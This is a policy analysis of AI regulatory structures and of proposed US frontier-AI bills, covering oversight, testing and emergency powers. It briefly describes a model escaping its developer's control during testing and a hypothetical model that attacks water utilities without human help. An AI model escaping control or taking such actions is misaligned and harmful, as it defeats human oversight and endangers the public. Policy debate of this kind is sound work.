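|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Court of Justice; Parliament or Council for delegated acts | 63 months, until model rules became enforceable | High-risk duties postponed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its staff, under ministers | Ministers | No binding rules | New name and narrower work in 2025 |
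| Cyberspace Administration of China | The CAC and six other bodies | Party and government leaders | 4 months | Labelling rules added in 2025 |
| California | Attorney general brings cases | Courts; legislature | 12 months | Yearly reviews begin in 2027 |
| New York | Attorney general and a financial services office | Courts; legislature | About 22 months | Legislators amended it before it took effect |

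The times in the table measure different things. The EU and the two states had to pass new statutes, while the CAC wrote a rule under existing laws. A fairer comparison with China is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted under the AI Act between September 2024 and July 2025. That took about ten months, and the code missed its legal deadline by more than two months.

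A comparison of five cases can't separate the effect of a regulator's structure from the effects of other differences between the cases. China adopted its rule quickly partly because one party controls the government, the legislature and the courts. California covers far fewer kinds of AI than the EU does. Most of the evidence also concerns what the laws provide, not how well they work. *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act* (Parisini and Dervishaj, 2025) gives the same warning about its survey of national authorities, which relied on official documents from before enforcement began.

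The cases still show what is possible. A democratic government can set up a respected testing body within months, and a legislature can pass a narrow AI law in a year. It is much less clear which of these arrangements would prevent a disaster.

### Are several regulators safer than one?

A developer of a popular model may soon answer to regulators in the EU, California, New York and Illinois at once. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that the benefits of such overlap can outweigh its drawbacks, as with a second set of brakes in a car. If one regulator is captured, short of staff or under political pressure, another may still act.

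This has happened in aviation, where most other countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did. It has also happened with AI. In March 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks, until OpenAI made changes. No other EU regulator had gone so far.

The benefit of having several regulators depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three regulators has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. Extra regulators help less when the developer might hide the flaw from all of them, because then none has the information needed to find it. If there is also a 20% chance of this, the chance that all three miss the flaw rises to about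 22%, compared with 44% for a single regulator.

Several regulators are also more likely than one to make a mistake. If three regulators each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless model, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 14%. A company that sells the same model everywhere may then have to follow the strictest regulator, even when that regulator is wrong.

Companies also face duplicated paperwork. They could have to report a single incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, under different definitions of a reportable incident. Regulators can also hinder each other. When one company builds a high-risk product on another company's model, a national authority in the EU must supervise the product and cooperate with the AI Office on the model. Króliński found no clear guidance on how they should investigate together. Christoph blames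 slow enforcement of the EU's privacy law on the division of work among 27 national authorities.

Overlap is much more burdensome for some tasks than for others. Several regulators can read the same incident report or test result at little extra expense and form their own views. California's provision for accepting a federal report in place of its own is a sensible way to avoid duplication. Separate licences are harder to justify, since any one regulator could block a release in every jurisdiction where the company can't easily offer a different version. State laws can act as a backup only while Congress leaves them in force. The safest approach for the federal government is probably to share evidence widely but make one body clearly responsible for emergency orders.

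## What kind of regulator would the bills before Congress create?

Congress's first proposals for a new technology regulator would have created a commission. In May 2022 Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act, under which five Senate-confirmed commissioners would have overseen large online platforms. An 18-member council, including engineers and company representatives, would have drafted standards for the commissioners to consider. Bennet and Senator Peter Welch reintroduced the bill a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, with wording that plainly covered AI. In July 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a different commission, which would have licensed the biggest platforms, but Congress passed neither their bill nor Bennet's.

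Legislators had begun to consider a government department instead of a commission even before *Slaughter* took away commissions' main protection. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have put an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

One practical reason to prefer a department is that a new agency takes a long time to start work. The CFPB took over its main powers a year after Congress created it and had no director for almost six months after that. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security from existing agencies in November 2002, and most of them had moved into it by the following March. A new five-member commission would also need a Senate vote to confirm each commissioner.

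### Three bills and one department

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Its first version was part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. The draft's most disputed provision would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Supporters thought a single national standard would spare companies from having to follow differing state rules, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.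 But the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Some Republicans also disliked it, including Chip Roy of Texas, who called overriding state law a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees. Trahan has since revised it. Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

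The other two proposals are newer. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a draft of its text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
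| Regulator's location | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Main condition on developers | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government-set safety standards |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary |
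| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The last row shows a large change since June. Jacobs calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, the only Republican backing any of the three bills, also wants to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards.

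SAFE would give the government the broadest control. CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit the inputs to a model's development, such as computing power. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on computing power would be much easier to enforce than a limit on capability growth, because a regulator can count chips but has no agreed way to measure how fast a model is improving.

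Unless Congress expressly provided otherwise, a new office in Commerce would also follow the default rules for departments. It would depend on annual appropriations, pay its staff on the federal scale and send its important rules to the White House for review, and it could face lawsuits over its final decisions. An AI bill that left all these defaults in place would give the regulator legal power over developers but little ability to hire people who understand their models.

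None of the proposals is close to becoming law. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump could veto a bill. Some members of both parties want to act quickly. In September, ten House members, including Obernolte and two other Republicans, urged their leaders to take up AI legislation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

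### Who would be in charge?

Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary would hold the most important power, which is to decide whether a model stays on the market. The President can dismiss the Secretary at any time, so the White House could in practice make that decision. Every office in the department answers to the Secretary and, through the Secretary, to the President.

The July version of FRONTIER gave the job to a new under secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that other under secretaries of commerce need a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. The Senate would have had no say in choosing an official who would have been "one of the most important figures in the world for frontier AI regulation".

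Skipping Senate confirmation would let the office open sooner but limit the under secretary's independence. The Constitution lets department heads appoint only "inferior" officers, whose work a superior directs. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Senate-confirmed official must be able to review the final decisions of patent judges appointed this way. The Commerce Secretary would therefore have to be able to overrule the under secretary. If Congress wants an AI regulator with its own authority, it should probably require Senate confirmation and allow a qualified acting head to serve until the Senate confirms someone.

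The Commerce Secretary is also responsible for helping American companies grow and sell abroad, which could conflict with regulating them. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it up because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety. Congress gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI office in Commerce would face a similar conflict whenever a safety test might delay a major American product. Requiring test findings to be published before the Secretary decides what to do would help here too.

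### Turning a testing body into a regulator

Commerce's great advantage is that it already houses CAISI. The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025 and gave it more national security work. CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers and helps companies find weaknesses.

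CAISI has no statute, so a future Secretary could close or reorganise it without asking Congress. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to establish CAISI in law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to fund it through a separate spending bill.

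Permanence alone wouldn't make CAISI a regulator. It would need the power to demand models and documents, even for models that a company uses only internally, to order changes, and to seek penalties. It would also need lawyers, investigators and a fair procedure for companies that dispute its findings.

Developers may become less open once the people testing their models can punish them. Aviation has partly solved this problem. American pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, so since 1976 they have been able to report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes names and passes on the lessons. An AI law could similarly let developers discuss early warning signs with CAISI in confidence while another office handled penalties. The law would need an exception for immediate dangers, so that the regulator could act if it learned that a model could attack hospitals.

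SAFE would give CAISI regulatory power. The July FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, although the June draft assigned broadly the same duties to CAISI's director. Creating a separate office would preserve CAISI's friendly relations with developers, but two small teams in one department might compete for the same few experts.

SAFE's plan to place government evaluators inside companies would solve much of the access problem. The NRC similarly stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. It normally moves them after no more than seven years at a site so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators would need a much shorter rotation because developers might quickly offer them jobs.

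FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check models and companies' safety practices. They can pay more than the government and could expand faster, but developers may favour lenient ones. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July FRONTIER Act tried to guard against this by having GAO report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. A yearly report would help Congress notice the problem, but assigning verifiers to companies, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat, would do more to prevent it.

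### Rival plans

OpenAI has also favoured building on CAISI. In March 2025 it proposed that companies work voluntarily with CAISI's predecessor and get relief from state AI laws in return. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a stricter plan, under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

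The institute objects that such a test is effective only if CAISI can keep up. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes a team 30 days, and the deadline is also 30 days. The teams could evaluate about 24 models a year, but if three developers submitted models in the same week, the third could release its model untested. Under a licensing law like MONITOR, the third model would stay off the market until someone had tested it, so a slow regulator would delay the developer instead of exposing the public to an untested model.

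Anthropic's proposals are harder to reconcile with one another. Dario Amodei's "FAA for AI" could block releases from its first day, but the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would make blocking a release much harder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

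Evaluators would register with Commerce and could take payment from the companies they evaluate, as long as it didn't depend on the results. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The government would then have to prove its case in court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A company that lost its best models for 18 days because of a private letter has an understandable interest in court review, which would also benefit other developers. But the "imminent" threshold may be too strict for a danger that is severe but unlikely. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion in damage next month. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a suspension that costs the developer $200 million is worthwhile, but a judge might find that a 2% chance isn't "imminent".

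Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic defends the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it has promoted since June. It admitted that a provision overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and has agreed to rewrite it.

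Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers above a computing threshold to take part before releasing a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's national laboratories have powerful computers, secure buildings and staff cleared to handle weapons secrets, all of which CAISI would have to borrow or build. But the department is less used to regulating companies, and it too has a mission to promote new technology.

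The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to a third department, Homeland Security. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The requirement for developers to keep this ability would be a useful addition to any of the three main bills, because an order to stop a model achieves nothing if the developer can't carry it out. However, dividing testing and emergency orders between departments would mean that one has to hand over to another during an emergency.

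Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a broader framework instead of another agency bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles to guide legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms. The principles are general, but they may still matter because Cantwell is the obvious candidate to chair the committee in January.

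### A dangerous model three months after enactment

Suppose the President signs one of these bills on 1 March 2027. On 1 June, a developer finishes a model that can break into the control systems of water utilities without human help. No earlier model could do this, and no standard mentions it.

**Under SAFE**, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately after enactment and could use them without waiting for a vote or for the rest of the new system to be in place. Jacobs says these powers are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

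Finding out about the model would be harder. Most of SAFE's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after enactment, or 1 September 2028. If those include the evaluators inside companies, the Secretary would until then have to depend on CAISI's voluntary tests, warnings from the developer, whistleblowers, or reports under state law. California and New York require reports of serious incidents, but a test result that reveals a new ability may not count as one if nobody has been hurt. If the developer kept the model for internal use and said nothing, the Secretary might learn of it only after an attack.

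**Under MONITOR**, the developer would need approval before releasing the model, provided licensing had already begun. This would protect the public best of the three, because the developer would have to give the regulator evidence before release. The regulator wouldn't have to detect the danger on its own or show that there was an emergency.

But three months is very little time to start a licensing system. Commerce would have to hire staff, decide what an application must contain and find verification organisations it trusts. The Super Intelligence Force has told developers to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and those auditors might help. If licensing hadn't started, the outcome would depend on whether officials could already use their power to block dangerous models. Approval before release also does little about a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, as happened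 in July.

**Under FRONTIER**, the new regulator could block the model once it had a head, a few staff and convincing evidence. Without binding federal standards, officials wouldn't have to show that the developer had broken a standard written before anyone knew about the new ability. But they would have to defend their own judgement of the danger, which a company would find easier to challenge than a finding that it had failed a required test.

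Early incident reports would help a regulator. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill gave companies 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", and that three of the four triggers for a report required no actual harm. Congress would do well to keep a definition like this in the statute, because officials may take years to settle one themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

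| Law | Who could stop the model | How soon | Main evidence in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE draft | Commerce Secretary | Almost immediately | Voluntary tests, the developer, whistleblowers, state reports |
| MONITOR | New regulator in Commerce | Before release, if licensing has begun | Independent verification |
| Revised FRONTIER | New regulator in Commerce | Once it has staff and evidence | Independent verification |
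| Anthropic's leaked draft | Commerce, with a court's agreement | After the court rules | Evaluators' reports |
| Existing export law | Commerce's export bureau | Within days, as with Fable 5 | The government's own assessment |

The last row shows that the government can already act quickly, though on doubtful legal authority. In its first three months, a new law might help mainly by giving the same kind of order a firmer legal basis. SAFE would provide that basis before it provided the means to know when an order is needed.

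Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait SAFE's biggest problem. Some delay is reasonable because the government would have to write standards, take comments and recruit evaluators able to work inside several companies. But in the 15 months between the discovery of the water-system model and the start of most duties, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow 18-fold at METR's latest rate, or more than fourfold at the older one. Standards that officials began writing in 2027 could be out of date by the time they took effect.

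Congress could start the simplest duties much earlier. A developer doesn't need a detailed standard to tell CAISI what its own tests found, or to give a few cleared evaluators access to a finished model. If those duties had begun 60 days after enactment, the Secretary would have had some warning by June. Detailed standards and penalties for breaking them could follow.

### What a hostile administration could do

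An administration might oppose AI regulation and want the law to fail, or it might use the law against companies that had displeased the President. The bills are vulnerable to these two dangers in different ways.

FRONTIER would give an administration of the first kind the least to dismantle. With no binding federal standards to enforce, officials could understaff the new office, accept lenient verifiers and ignore the incident reports. The reports would still be useful if state officials or Congress could see them. The July bill also included a public register of large frontier developers, so outsiders would at least know which companies the law covered.

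MONITOR would be harder to neglect. If officials stopped processing applications, developers couldn't lawfully release new models and would soon complain. An administration that wanted no regulation would have to keep approving models, including any that independent verifiers had warned about. It could do that, but each approval would be a recorded decision by a named official.

The same feature makes MONITOR the most dangerous of the bills under a vindictive President. Officials could delay a disfavoured company's model for months without formally refusing it, which could ruin the company in such a fast-moving market. A deadline for each decision, written reasons and a fast appeal would help. If the regulator missed the deadline, a court could order a decision within days. That would be safer than automatic approval, which would let an administration clear models simply by not testing them.

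SAFE is exposed to both dangers because so much depends on the Commerce Secretary. A Secretary who disliked the law could set weak standards and never issue an emergency order. One who wanted to punish a company could block its model, and evaluators inside the company would know much about its plans. Congress could require the Secretary to justify an emergency order to a judge soon after issuing it, while leaving the order in force until the judge ruled. This would allow faster action than Anthropic's draft, which requires the government to go to court first.

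The one protection in SAFE that the Secretary couldn't switch off is that developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. After the July hack, for example, a law like this would have given Hugging Face a claim for its losses, whatever federal officials thought. Lawsuits can't undo a catastrophe, and the largest disasters could cost more than any developer could pay. But having to pay for smaller accidents would give companies a reason to improve their controls, even under an administration that never inspected them.

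The long wait would also give developers good reason to delay complying. If SAFE became law on 1 July 2027, most of its duties would begin on 1 January 2029, 19 days before the next President takes office. The Trump administration would write the standards and hire the first evaluators, but its successor would decide whether to enforce those standards.
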